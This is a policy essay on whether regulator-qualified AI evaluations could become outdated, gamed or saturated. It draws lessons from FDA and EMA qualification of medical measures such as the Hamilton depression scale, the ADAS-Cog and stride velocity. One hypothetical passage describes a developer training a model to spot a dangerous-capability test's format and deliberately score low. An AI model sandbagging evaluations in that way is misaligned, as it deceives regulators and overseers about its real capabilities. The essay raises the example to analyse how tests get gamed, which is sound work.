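# Whether officially qualified AI evaluations would lock in outdated or gameable measures

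## What it means to qualify a measure, and how a qualified measure can fail

Qualification is a regulator's public decision that anyone may rely on a particular measuring tool for a stated purpose. The idea comes from drug regulation. A company testing a new medicine has to measure something, such as tumour size, walking distance or a patient's answers to a questionnaire, and persuade the regulator that the measurement means what the company takes it to mean. Qualification lets one group make that case once for everyone, when otherwise each company might have to make it again for each product.

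Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy want governments to do the same for tests of AI systems. The worry is that a test could stop being a good measure after governments qualify it, because AI systems change within months and developers would have strong reasons to do well on an official test. People can go on using an official measure long after that happens.

### Endpoints, tools and contexts of use

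An endpoint is the outcome that a clinical trial measures to decide whether a treatment works. Survival is one endpoint, and a fall in blood pressure is another, although patients care about blood pressure mainly because high pressure leads to strokes and heart attacks. A fall in blood pressure is therefore a surrogate endpoint, which means that it predicts the benefit to the patient, or is reasonably likely to, but does not measure that benefit directly.

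A drug development tool is any method, material or measure that aids the development and review of drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs qualification programmes for three types. Biomarkers are objectively measured characteristics of the body, such as a laboratory value or a feature on a scan. Clinical outcome assessments measure how patients feel or function, often by questionnaire. Animal models are used in place of human patients in certain efficacy studies. A tool is different from an endpoint, which is the specific result a trial uses the tool to measure. For example, a breathlessness questionnaire is a tool, and the change in its score after twelve weeks could be an endpoint. Some tools never supply an endpoint. A biomarker may be used only to select suitable patients, which can make a trial smaller and shorter.

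The context of use is the stated set of circumstances in which people may rely on a qualified tool. FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* describes it as the boundary within which the available data justify using the tool. If the FDA qualified a questionnaire for adults with heart failure, a company could not assume that the decision covered children with the same disease. Someone would have to submit new data and request a wider context of use.

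Congress put qualification into statute in 2016. The U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools* defines it as an official determination that a tool and its proposed context of use "can be relied upon to have a specific interpretation and application" in drug development and review. So when the FDA qualifies a questionnaire, it certifies that a given score has a specific meaning in specific circumstances, not that the questionnaire is good in general.

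Qualification legally allows anyone to use the tool within that context to support a drug's approval or its use in trials, though the owner of a qualified questionnaire can still charge a reasonable fee. The FDA will generally not reconsider whether the tool is suitable. Qualification does not change the standard of evidence for approving a drug, so a company can use a qualified measure and still fail to show that its drug works. The FDA can rescind or modify a qualification when new information undermines it.

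To get a measure qualified, an applicant sends the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, then the full evidence. The FDA can reject the project at each stage. A drug company with its own products to test can apply, but the FDA prefers consortia, partly because the work often costs more than a single organisation can afford.

### Accepted, qualified and required measures

People often run together three kinds of official standing.

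A measure is *accepted* when the regulator agrees to its use in a particular application. The FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) explains that a company may use an unqualified tool if the division reviewing its drug agrees that the tool is scientifically appropriate. That agreement does not qualify the tool, and the next company may have to show again that it is appropriate. Even a measure that has supported claims on an approved drug's label remains unqualified, according to the FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA) Qualification Program*. The FDA also recognises that some tools gain acceptance simply because clinicians already use them.

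A *qualified* measure has the general standing described above: any company may use it within its context of use.

A *required* measure is one that the law obliges a developer to use. The FDA's Animal Rule, which covers certain drugs against medical emergencies, shows how this differs from qualification. Companies that take this route must submit well-controlled efficacy studies in animals. They can use an animal model that the FDA has qualified to produce this evidence, but they don't have to.

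AI policy already includes the looser kind of requirement. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a 2025 White House budget office memo that requires US agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use. A rule that named one benchmark and a pass mark would be much more restrictive, and it would be a requirement even if nobody had qualified the benchmark.

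Qualification in the United States is voluntary, and the FDA tells companies that they do not have to use qualified outcome measures in their trials. When the agency qualifies a biomarker, it does not endorse a particular way of measuring it, so a company can use another method if it shows reviewers that the method performs similarly.

Qualification could lead to lock-in through caution alone, even though no rule requires companies to keep using the measure already in general use. Lock-in is the continued use of a measure because switching is costly or risky, although a better one exists. A company that picks the qualified tool knows that the regulator will accept it, but one that picks a newer and perhaps better tool has to justify it, and may learn late in the process that the reviewers disagree.

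The strength of that pull depends partly on how many measures are qualified, and the number can be small. FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, the page for a parallel programme covering medical devices, listed 21 qualified tools on 22 March 2026, the earliest from October 2017. Most of the measures that reviewers accept from device makers have presumably not been qualified.

### What qualifying an AI evaluation would involve

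An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, including the tasks, the procedure and the scoring. A benchmark is an AI evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score for comparing models.

Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities. A low score on one favours the developer, because it suggests that the model adds little to the danger. In 2023 Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, studied whether a language model helped people plan a biological attack. Ho and colleagues report that plans made with the model were no more viable than plans made with the internet alone. This result covers models from 2023 and may not hold for later ones.

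Other evaluations measure safety behaviour. A tester might put several thousand questions to a model and record the share of answers free of stereotyping language. A high score favours the developer here, so the developer would be tempted to make the model seem better behaved than it is, whereas on the attack-planning test the temptation would be to make it seem less capable.

A proposal from inside the FDA gives the clearest picture of what qualifying an AI evaluation would mean. Gallas, Amgad and colleagues (2019), in *MDDT Proposal*, asked the device programme to consider a shared test set for algorithms that read breast cancer slides. The algorithms estimate how much of the tissue around a tumour is occupied by a type of immune cell, a figure that helps doctors judge a patient's outlook. The plan ran as follows:

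1. Pathologists mark small square regions on scanned slides.
2. Several other pathologists look at the same regions through a microscope, and each gives a percentage for the immune cells.
3. A company runs its algorithm on the scanned images and gets its own percentages.
4. Software supplied with the test set compares the two, following a statistical plan fixed in advance.

The company would not have to find slides, recruit pathologists or design the analysis. FDA reviewers could go straight to the results without assessing the study design, and they could compare competing products on the same basis. The context of use was narrow, covering only algorithms that measure this one quantity in breast cancer.

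Even this modest proposal faced the problem that a test loses its value if developers can train on it. This problem doesn't arise when a blood pressure cuff is used to test a drug, because a drug can't be trained. Gallas and colleagues intended to make the data public, and said they would work out with the FDA whether to control its release, given the need to ensure that companies used the data "only after algorithm training is complete".

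In qualifying a measure for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, a regulator might decide that a score below a certain level on these tasks, with these software tools and this many attempts, supports the conclusion that a model gives a novice no material help with a certain kind of weapon. Any developer could then rely on that interpretation of the score. The context of use would be much harder to write than for the breast cancer algorithms, each of which does one job. A general-purpose model can do more with better tools or more time, so the regulator would have to state which set-ups the conclusion covers and revisit that statement as set-ups change.

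No government appears to have qualified an evaluation of a general-purpose AI model as of October 2026, though this is hard to prove. The position in medicine is less clear. The breast cancer test set was not on the FDA's device list of 22 March 2026, and according to the project's page, the team was still pursuing FDA qualification on 1 January 2026. Data from the pilot study are in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, where researchers can use them to develop statistical methods, but being in the catalog is not the same as being qualified. The device list does include the University of California San Francisco's Lethal Arrhythmia Database, which was qualified on 28 March 2024. If device makers use it to test AI that detects dangerous heart rhythms, it would count as a qualified AI evaluation in a narrow medical sense.

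On 8 December 2025 the FDA (2025) announced its first qualified AI drug development tool, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in drug trials. The FDA reviewed studies of the AI's performance and found that pathologists using it matched expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. But it qualified the AI as a tool for testing drugs, not the method used to test the AI, so the decision is not a precedent for qualifying AI evaluations.

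Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that AI companies play a key role in designing and promoting the evaluations that policymakers then treat as if they were agreed standards. Because new benchmarks appear constantly and experts agree little about which one suits which purpose, a company can choose the test that makes it look best. Having an official test would make that choice harder to defend, which is a real argument for qualification. But every developer would also know exactly which test to prepare for.

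### Outdated, gamed and saturated measures

A qualified measure can fail in three ways. It becomes *outdated* when what it measures is no longer what people most need to know, or when a better measure of the same thing exists. It is *gamed* when somebody raises or lowers the score without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. It *saturates* when the best systems score so close to the limit that the test no longer separates them.

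Gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This can happen without anyone intending it. Test questions and answers can end up in the large amounts of text that developers use to train their models, a problem known as contamination, and scores then rise because the model was trained on the questions.

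A hypothetical test of whether a model helps with weapon-making consists of 500 chemistry questions, written when models could do little except answer questions. The developers have kept the questions out of their training data and nobody has tampered with anything, so the score accurately measures how well a model answers chemistry questions. But models have since learned to operate software, order materials and work through a long project with few instructions. The danger now comes from these abilities, which the test does not measure, so the test is outdated even though its scores are accurate.

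In a second imaginary example, a regulator finished the test last month. Its tasks are long projects with real software, which is the capability that now matters. A developer trains its model to recognise tasks in this format and do badly on them. The score drops, but the model is as capable as before for anyone who phrases the request differently. This test is current but gamed, so Goodhart's law fully applies to it. The law does not explain the failure of the chemistry questions, which became outdated without anyone targeting them.

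A saturated test may be relevant, and its scores may be genuine. If every leading model gets 98% of the chemistry questions right, the test still shows that they all know a lot of chemistry, but it cannot show which knows more or whether next year's model is a small improvement or a large one.

These failures need different repairs. Fresh questions in the same format would help against contamination, but they wouldn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Harder questions would fix saturation but might not reduce gaming. Some failures are also easier for a regulator to notice than others. Saturation is visible in the scores, while gaming can look like an improvement in safety. An outdated test may keep producing sensible, well-spread scores for years, with no sign in them that it needs replacing.

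## Medical endpoints that outlasted better ones

Medical researchers sometimes keep using a measure for decades after critics have published its faults and other researchers have offered replacements. The best-documented case is a rating scale for depression. A test of memory and language for Alzheimer's disease and a timed walk for children with a muscle-wasting disease have similar histories, although a newer alternative to the walk has gained official standing. As of March 2026, none of the three older measures appeared in *Qualified Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA)*, FDA's list of outcome measures qualified for drug trials, so something other than FDA qualification kept them in use.

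### The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale

The British psychiatrist Max Hamilton developed his depression scale in the late 1950s, when the first antidepressants were appearing and doctors needed a consistent way to record whether patients got better. He published it in *A rating scale for depression* (1960). The usual version has 17 items, among them low mood, guilt, insomnia, anxiety and loss of energy. A clinician interviews the patient, scores each item and adds up the scores. A higher total means a more severe illness. According to *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001), Hamilton intended it for hospital patients already diagnosed with depression. He himself thought it needed further revision.

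The Hamilton scale quickly became the standard measure anyway. Worboys (2013), in *The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, dates its rise to the mid-1960s. In the United States, the National Institute of Mental Health used a version with three extra items in its programme for evaluating new drugs, then went back to the ordinary one. The scale was simple and fitted the questions clinicians were already starting to ask. As results accumulated, it gained an advantage unrelated to its quality, because a company that wanted to compare its new drug with older ones needed scores on the scale the older trials had used. Worboys also argues that people used the scale to present depression as a short, curable illness rather than a chronic one. If he is right, the scale helped shape the idea of depression that people later used to judge it.

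In 2004 R. Michael Bagby, a specialist in test construction in Toronto, and four colleagues published a review of 70 studies of the scale. They found that clinicians who rated the same patient usually arrived at similar totals, and that the totals agreed reasonably well with other measures of depression. But they also found problems with the individual items and with what the total meant.

Several items combine symptoms that don't belong on a single scale of severity. The item for general bodily symptoms covers heaviness, diffuse backache and loss of energy. On the guilt item, a patient with hallucinations about guilt scores higher than one who only feels guilty, though the first may not feel more guilt. The items also carry unequal weight. Constant tiredness adds two points, while constant weeping can add three or four.

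A total built from such items can mean different things. One patient's score might fall by six points because she sleeps through the night and worries less about her health, and another's might fall by six because his mood lifts. Bagby's team found that studies disagreed about which items rise and fall together, which suggests that the scale measures more than one thing. The scale was also out of date, because it has items for hypochondria and for patients' failure to recognise that they are ill, which were not criteria for depression in the American diagnostic manual of the time, but none for oversleeping or weight gain, which were criteria.

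Three of the 17 items on the Hamilton scale concern insomnia. Across 109 trials, antidepressants beat placebo by an average of about two points on the scale, according to figures in the 2026 review *From Resistance to Redesign*. A drug that took one point off each sleep item and did nothing else would therefore look better than the average antidepressant. No sleeping pill appears to have won approval as an antidepressant in this way, but this concern affected the development of agomelatine, an antidepressant that acts on the receptors for melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep. Researchers had to analyse the items separately to show that the drug did more than improve sleep.

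Bagby's team wanted to retire the scale. A 2002 revision had given interviewers clearer instructions but kept all 17 items, so most of the faults remained. The drug company Eli Lilly paid for part of the review. Drug companies had an interest in its conclusion, since Bagby argued that errors in depression scales were keeping medicines off the market.

Replacements for the Hamilton scale already existed. The Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), from 1979, was designed to pick up change during treatment. The Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology, from 1985, covers all nine criteria for depression in the diagnostic manual and gives every item the same range of scores. Bagby's team considered both better than the Hamilton scale but thought they fell short because their developers had not used the best statistical methods for choosing items. Another approach, from Per Bech and colleagues,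 was a separate score made from the Hamilton items most central to depression, such as low mood and loss of pleasure.

Carroll (2005) defended the scale in *Why the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale Endures*, rejecting the standard by which critics judged it. He argued that Hamilton built it to record how ill a patient is, and that because depressed patients suffer from anxiety and bodily complaints, a good scale should cover these even if the total then measures several things. He saw no point in building a new scale around the official definition of depression, which he regarded as a convention with little power to predict or explain anything. He also wrote that the evidence for the MADRS being more sensitive came from only 35 patients, and that a large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) had found the Hamilton scale slightly better at detecting change. He did object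 to the unauthorised versions in circulation, which had up to 28 items.

Carroll's point about purpose is good. A doctor who wants to know how much a patient is suffering may reasonably want a broad score. But a drug trial has to test whether the drug relieves depression, and with a broad score an improvement in sleep or anxiety can be mistaken for an improvement in mood. His evidence on performance is weaker than it sounds, because the meta-analysis was a conference poster he had co-written in 2000. Fifteen years after his letter, though, *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale* cited independent evaluations that judged the MADRS superior.

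Even so, the choice of scale seems to make little difference to the average result. *From Resistance to Redesign* reports a meta-analysis that compared the 109 Hamilton trials with 28 that used the MADRS. To make the scales comparable, the analysts divided the difference between drug and placebo by the spread of patients' scores, which gave 0.27 on the Hamilton scale and 0.30 on the MADRS.

That difference affects how many patients a company must recruit. By a standard formula, a trial needs roughly 15.7/*d*² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d*, expressed in this way, at the usual 5% significance level. That comes to about 215 patients per group with the older Hamilton scale and 174 with the newer MADRS, or about 430 and 350 in total for a trial with two groups. Even this saving may not be real, because the two values of *d* come from different trials, often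 of different drugs.

The comparison also averages only completed trials, so it leaves out any drugs that the Hamilton scale kept from being developed. Companies spent decades choosing drugs partly by their effect on Hamilton scores, which may have favoured drugs that resembled the earliest antidepressants. A drug that helped in ways the scale misses might never have reached a large trial.

Regulators did not insist on the scale. In 2004 an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had always been willing to accept other valid instruments, that some development programmes were already using the MADRS, and that the agency would accept the Inventory too. Yet around the scale's fiftieth anniversary, many companies were reportedly afraid to run a depression trial without it, because leaving it out would look odd and suggest that they lacked confidence in their drug. This is an informed impression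 of the industry, not a survey finding. If it is accurate, companies treated an optional scale as compulsory.

The scale has since become less dominant. It was still the most common outcome measure in depression trials in 2020, according to that year's meta-analysis of MADRS trials, but *From Resistance to Redesign* describes the MADRS as increasingly the preferred endpoint in newer brain stimulation trials. This shift has come more than forty years after the MADRS appeared.

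### The ADAS-Cog in early Alzheimer's disease

The Hamilton scale was flawed from the start. The Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale (ADAS-Cog) suited its original purpose well enough but became outdated when researchers began to study different patients.

The test dates from 1984 and has 11 parts, which cover memory, language and the ability to carry out simple actions. Scores run from 0 to 70, with higher scores meaning greater impairment. Its developers intended it for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Drug companies later turned to people at an earlier stage, including those with mild cognitive impairment, who have memory problems but still manage daily life. *Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale variants in mild cognitive impairment* (Podhorna, Krahnke and colleagues, 2016) explains that these people tend to get a perfect score on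 eight of the 11 parts. Medical researchers call this form of saturation a ceiling effect. By then the test had been almost universal in Alzheimer's drug trials for two decades.

Podhorna and colleagues looked at two years of data on 382 people with mild cognitive impairment, whose scores worsened by an average of 0.9 points out of 70. The test was only part of the reason for this tiny change, because 176 of the 382 had no sign of Alzheimer's disease in their spinal fluid and may not have been declining at all. But even the 206 with signs of the disease worsened by only 1.9 points.

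If a drug achieved a valuable 30% slowing of decline, the difference between drug and placebo after two years would be 0.27 points among all 382 people, while individual changes had a standard deviation of 4.45 points. According to the formula for trial size, a trial would need about 4,300 patients in each group to detect that difference. A trial that recruited only people with signs of the disease in their spinal fluid would still need about 1,200 in each group.

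Researchers tried to repair the test by adding harder tasks or dropping the easy ones. Podhorna and colleagues compared versions with three, five and 13 parts against the original. Dividing the average decline by its standard deviation gives a simple measure of sensitivity. For people with mild cognitive impairment, their data give 0.20 for the original test and between 0.20 and 0.24 for the variants, little or no improvement. The team found the case for changing the length of the test "less than compelling", particularly in this group, though harder tasks seemed to help somewhat in people with mild Alzheimer's disease.

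The Catch-Cog project assembled a new set of tests for early disease. In a study of 158 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's, *Assessing cognition and daily function in early dementia using the cognitive-functional composite* reports that scores on the new tests spread out well, while ADAS-Cog scores bunched towards one end. Yet the new set includes three of ADAS-Cog's memory and orientation tasks. Those tasks are less prone to ceiling effects than the rest of ADAS-Cog, but *Cognition comes of age* also supports reusing them because trial staff and regulators already know them and researchers have plenty of data on how they work. If a replacement has to be familiar, it will tend to keep parts of the old measure.

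The FDA published new draft guidance on early Alzheimer's disease in 2018, well after the ceiling effects had become known. In March 2026, *Baseline FDG-PET Brain hypometabolism as a predictive biomarker of cognitive decline* still described the ADAS-Cog as the gold standard for cognition in Alzheimer's trials. One paper's description doesn't show how many companies now use the test as their main endpoint.

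### Stride velocity and the six-minute walk test

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that weakens children's muscles until they can no longer walk. Trials in children who can still walk have usually used the six-minute walk test as their main endpoint. In this test, a child walks as far as possible in six minutes on a flat, hard surface. The test has obvious weaknesses. Families may have to travel a long way to a specialist centre, and the child may be tired or ill that day. A child can also walk considerably further if someone offers a reward.

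The French company Sysnav makes a wearable device that avoids these problems. The child wears a sensor at the ankle during ordinary life, and software calculates the speed of every stride. The measure, stride velocity 95th centile (SV95C), is the speed that 95% of the child's strides fall below, so it reflects the child's fastest strides. About 180 hours of recording, which takes two to three weeks, gives a stable figure.

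The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's counterpart to the FDA, qualified the measure in two steps. Its *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019) let companies use it as a secondary endpoint, which supports a trial's main result without deciding it. The evidence came mainly from comparisons with older tests in 45 children. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, SV95C had a correlation of 0.54 with the walk test and 0.65 with the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, a set of 17 movement tasks.

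In the same data, the length of a child's longest strides agreed better with the walk test (0.68) than SV95C did. But as the disease progressed, stride length fell by only 2.4%, while SV95C fell by 8.5%. If the company had considered only agreement with the old test, it would have picked the measure that was worse at showing decline.

In July 2023 the EMA promoted SV95C to a possible primary endpoint, the one on which a trial's main result depends, for children aged four and over. Its *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023) drew on 125 patients and describes gaps in the evidence. In surveys, patients and their families cared more about climbing stairs, avoiding falls and getting in and out of a chair unaided than about top speed. Changes in SV95C over time poorly matched changes in the older tests, which the reviewers found "of some concern". They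 also rejected the company's case that a change of 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second would matter to a patient. *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification* (2024), which presents the data behind the decision, still describes that threshold as clinically meaningful.

The EMA still qualified the measure, arguing mainly that it was potentially interchangeable with the walk test. But a company that uses SV95C as its primary endpoint must support a good result with consistent findings on established endpoints for the trial to count as a success. The EMA expects the same support when a company uses the walk test.

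SV95C is better than the walk test in some respects. It revealed decline after three months, while the traditional tests took nine, according to *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification*. Rabbia, Guridi Ormazabal and colleagues (2024) report the same advantage in *Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function Over Shorter Intervals*, though several of them work for the drug company Roche or for Sysnav. But *Evolving regulatory perspectives on digital health technologies for medicinal product development* notes that SV95C does not capture endurance, which the walk test does. That matters because patients in the EMA's survey data considered tiredness while walking and the distance they could cover before stopping among the best signs of improvement.

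### Why comparison with the old measure favours it

A regulator judging a new measure usually cannot directly observe what the measure is meant to capture, such as a child's true walking ability. The regulator can instead compare the new measure with one that doctors already trust. This is sensible, but it favours measures that share the old one's faults.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that children's distances in the walk test differ because of two unrelated factors, true walking ability and motivation that day, which contribute equally. A perfect new measure would reflect ability alone, so its correlation with the walk test would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, because half the variation in the walk test comes from motivation.

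Now suppose a second candidate copies the walk test, including its sensitivity to motivation, and adds a small random error with a fifth of the variance of ability. It would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the walk test but only 0.67 with true ability. A regulator who judged candidates by their agreement with the walk test would choose this copy over the perfect measure.

The correlations for SV95C range from 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the test and the data set. They can support opposite conclusions, because SV95C may disagree with the walk test either because it leaves out motivation, which would be a strength, or because it leaves out endurance, which would be a weakness.

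Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing both measures with a later outcome. In Duchenne muscular dystrophy, one such outcome is the age at which a child stops walking, which predicts when the child will need help with breathing. If SV95C predicted that age better than the walk test did, the walk test would no longer be the standard. The applicant told the EMA that it was collecting such data, but this takes years, and the walk test remains the reference in the meantime.

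The case for the standard depression scale is more circular. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* supports the validity of the Hamilton scale by noting that researchers judge other depression scales against it. In 2017 the FDA qualified a newer scale, the Symptoms of Major Depressive Disorder Scale, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. The qualification covers adults whose Hamilton score is above 18, so a company that wants to rely on the new scale must first administer the old one. Trial staff therefore still have an incentive to inflate Hamilton scores so that patients qualify.

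The preference for established measures extends to new technology. In April 2026 FDA officials described two AI-based tools that the agency had accepted into a programme for novel methods but not yet qualified. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) explains that both build on established outcome assessments, and that each is "not a brand-new endpoint" but a potentially better way to capture an existing one. Such tools may well make measurement more consistent, but they will not help if the established assessment measures the wrong thing.

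### Whether qualification causes lock-in

If qualification locked measures in, companies should be relying heavily on the measures the FDA has qualified. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public records on 86 outcome assessments in the qualification programme, then searched drug approval documents to see which of the qualified assessments had been used.

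By 10 October 2024 the FDA had qualified seven of the 86. Qualification had taken about six years on average, and all seven applications predated the 2016 law that gave the programme its present form. Only three of the seven had helped the agency weigh the benefits and risks of new medicines, 11 in total. None had served as a primary endpoint. The new depression questionnaire, which took more than seven years to qualify, had not contributed to any approval.

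The most successful of the seven, the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, does not owe its success to qualification. It asks patients with heart failure about their symptoms and daily limitations, and it had already featured in the evidence for several drugs before the FDA qualified it in 2020. In chronic lung disease, Yang and colleagues found three drugs whose makers had used a qualified symptom diary in their trials, but whose labels instead reported results from the older, unqualified St George's Respiratory Questionnaire.

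These figures are limited evidence. Yang and most of the other authors work at Genentech, a drug company with an interest in a faster and more useful programme. They counted only approved medicines, so they would have missed a qualified measure used in a trial that was still running. Little has changed since, though. The FDA's list still had seven entries in March 2026, and Reasner and colleagues report that applicants submitted no full evidence packages in 2024 and only two in 2025.

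The most important limitation is that the FDA's decision letters qualified the seven measures for exploratory use and called for more work on how well they perform. An exploratory endpoint can suggest ideas for later research, but a company can't normally base its case for approval on one. When one company asked whether it could use a qualified lung-disease measure as a secondary endpoint, the FDA told it to keep the measure exploratory. Qualification therefore gave companies little of the certainty that might have kept them using these measures.

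The FDA's programme for medical devices has gone further by qualifying the same heart failure questionnaire for use as a primary or secondary endpoint. An AI evaluation would resemble that stronger kind of qualification if developers could rely on its score to show that a model was safe to release. The weak uptake of the seven drug measures is poor evidence of how firmly people would hold on to such an evaluation.

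In Europe, qualification has so far helped a new measure compete with an old one. The applicant for SV95C told the EMA that the 2019 decision had helped get the measure into several trials, and that qualifying it as a primary endpoint would reinforce the trend. *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure*, a 2026 review, found 14 ongoing studies related to the SV95C qualification. Companies could try the measure with little risk because they could add it as a secondary endpoint and keep the walk test.

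The medical cases therefore count against the idea that qualification is the main cause of lock-in. The Hamilton scale and the ADAS-Cog became entrenched without qualification, and the FDA's qualified alternative to the Hamilton scale has made no visible difference. The old measures had a record of acceptance, which gave each company a reason to use them again.

### What a company risks by switching

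An example with invented numbers shows how strong that reason can be. A company is planning the final trial of a drug programme that will be worth $500 million if the regulator accepts the results. A new endpoint is more sensitive than the old one, so using it would let the company enrol 100 fewer patients and save $5 million, at $50,000 per patient.

The company also thinks the new endpoint would lower its chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points, because reviewers might question the company's interpretation of it. The expected cost of that risk is 15% of $500 million, or $75 million. Switching would leave the company $70 million worse off on average.

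| | Effect of switching to the new endpoint |
|---|---|
| 100 fewer patients at $50,000 each | $5 million saved |
| 15-point lower chance of acceptance on $500 million | $75 million expected loss |
| Net effect | $70 million expected loss |

Even a company that is not unusually cautious would have reason to keep the old endpoint. If the new one saved $5 million, a drop of just one percentage point in the chance of acceptance would cancel the benefit. If the chance dropped by 15 points, the new endpoint would have to reduce enrolment by more than 1,500 patients to justify the switch, and many trials enrol fewer patients than that in total.

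The example assumes that rejection would cost the company the whole $500 million, though the company might be able to reduce the loss by running another trial. The example also leaves out the best reason to switch: a better endpoint may detect a benefit that the old one misses. But that advantage would have to raise the programme's overall chance of success by 14 points to make up the remaining $70 million. A company might expect such a gain if its drug works in a way the old endpoint can't measure, but probably not if the drug resembles existing treatments.

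Each company has a reason to wait for another to use the new endpoint first, even when switching would save the companies money as a group. Suppose that one trial with the new endpoint would settle any doubts about it, and that 20 later trials would then save $5 million each. The total savings of $100 million would exceed the $75 million that the first company puts at risk, but that company would bear the whole risk and its competitors would collect most of the savings.

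Qualification could break this deadlock because a consortium can gather the evidence before any company risks a drug on the new endpoint. If the regulator's decision cut the expected drop in acceptance from 15 points to half a point, the risk would cost $2.5 million and the switch would pay. If the regulator qualified only the old endpoint, in terms strong enough for companies to rely on, the old endpoint would become an even safer choice for them. A regulator that wanted companies to switch would have to qualify the new measure soon after it proved better, which is hard when qualification takes six years.

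## How a qualified drug development tool is revised or withdrawn

A regulator can help companies switch to a better measure by qualifying the new one or by withdrawing the old one's qualification. Congress has given the FDA the power to withdraw a drug development tool's qualification and left the agency almost complete freedom about when to do so. There is little sign that the FDA has ever used this power.

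### The power to rescind

The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, may rescind or modify a qualification after determining that the tool "is not appropriate" for its context of use. This power comes from the 2016 law (21 U.S.C. § 357(b)(3)). The FDA intends to leave the decision to the internal committee that qualifies tools.

In November 2025, the FDA qualified the enzyme glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH) for detecting liver damage in certain drug trial participants. Doctors running a trial normally watch for such damage by measuring other enzymes that leak out of injured liver cells. Some of these also leak from injured muscle, so a high reading in a patient with a muscle disease may have nothing to do with the liver. GLDH helps doctors tell liver injury from muscle injury. The qualification covers participants whose standard readings are high because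 of muscle injury or degeneration, when doctors suspect that a drug has harmed the liver. In its decision letter, *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), the FDA tells companies to use GLDH alongside the standard liver tests and warns that nobody has studied it in patients who already have liver disease.

If later trials found that GLDH rises in some muscle diseases even when the liver is healthy, there would be a clear case for rescinding or narrowing the qualification. Under the statute, the Secretary may base the decision on "new information that calls into question the basis for such qualification". Congress did not define "new information", and the word "may" makes it a possible reason for rescission rather than a requirement. The FDA reads the power broadly, and says in its 2020 guidance that it may also act on "other regulatory and scientific considerations". An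 error in the original data would presumably be enough, and a change in how laboratories run the test might be too.

If the FDA decides to rescind a qualification, the organisation that applied for it has one procedural right, which is to request a meeting about the reasons. The agency must hold that meeting before the change takes effect, and it also intends to give its reasons in writing. For GLDH, the applicant is the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together to develop drug development tools. The institute would be arguing with the body that had just decided against it, and the statute gives it no power to block or delay the decision beyond that meeting.

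Companies using the tool in their trials have no right to a meeting under this provision, although they may have far more to lose. According to the guidance, the FDA would notify a company whose study was affected, and the company should then ask its FDA reviewers what, if anything, it needs to do. Neither the statute nor the guidance guarantees that a trial already under way can finish on the old terms. This gives the FDA a reason to hesitate, since rescinding a widely used tool could disrupt many trials at once.

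Rescission would not ban the tool, which would then have the same status that the Hamilton scale has always had. Reviewers who knew why the FDA had rescinded the qualification would probably be sceptical if a company asked to use the tool, but companies and reviewers who were attached to it could go on using it.

### What the law leaves out

A qualification under section 357 has no expiry date. The FDA does not have to review a qualified tool after any set period or act when somebody develops a better one.

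The lack of any duty to replace inferior tools matters most for lock-in. If researchers discovered an enzyme that distinguished liver damage from muscle damage twice as accurately as GLDH, GLDH would still work as well as it did when the FDA qualified it. It would therefore be hard to call GLDH inappropriate for its context of use, and the discovery wouldn't cast doubt on the evidence behind the original decision. The FDA could perhaps argue that a tool becomes inappropriate once a much better one is available, but nobody could use this paragraph to make the agency take that view.

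The law has not required any review of the tools that companies use to show that drugs work, though Congress wrote end dates and reviews into neighbouring sections. The section before the one on tools lets companies ask the FDA to designate an advanced manufacturing technology. It bars the agency from considering new requests after 1 October 2032, though technologies designated by then can keep their status. The section after the one on tools ordered the Secretary to review the official names of drugs within a reasonable time after October 1962, and again whenever he thought it necessary, to see whether any needed revising.

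There are good reasons not to set an expiry date. Companies plan drug programmes years ahead, and a qualification that might lapse before the final trial's results were in would give them less of the certainty that makes qualification worth having. Somebody would also have to pay for the renewal, and the consortium that gathered the original evidence may have broken up. But because qualifications don't currently expire, an old tool stays in place whenever the FDA is too busy or unsure to act. An expiry date would make somebody defend the tool periodically, and AI evaluations could have one too.

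### Changing a tool instead of removing it

Most tools that need attention will need revision rather than withdrawal, and the process depends on who proposes the change and what it alters. The FDA's guidance lets the original applicant change the tool itself by starting at the second of the three stages, the plan for gathering evidence. The Critical Path Institute could do this to combine GLDH with a second enzyme for the same patients and purpose. Extending GLDH to patients with existing liver disease would change the context of use, so the institute would have to start again with a new letter of intent. Anyone else has to start with a letter of intent even to change only the tool, though the original applicant can transfer ownership of the project by formal letter.

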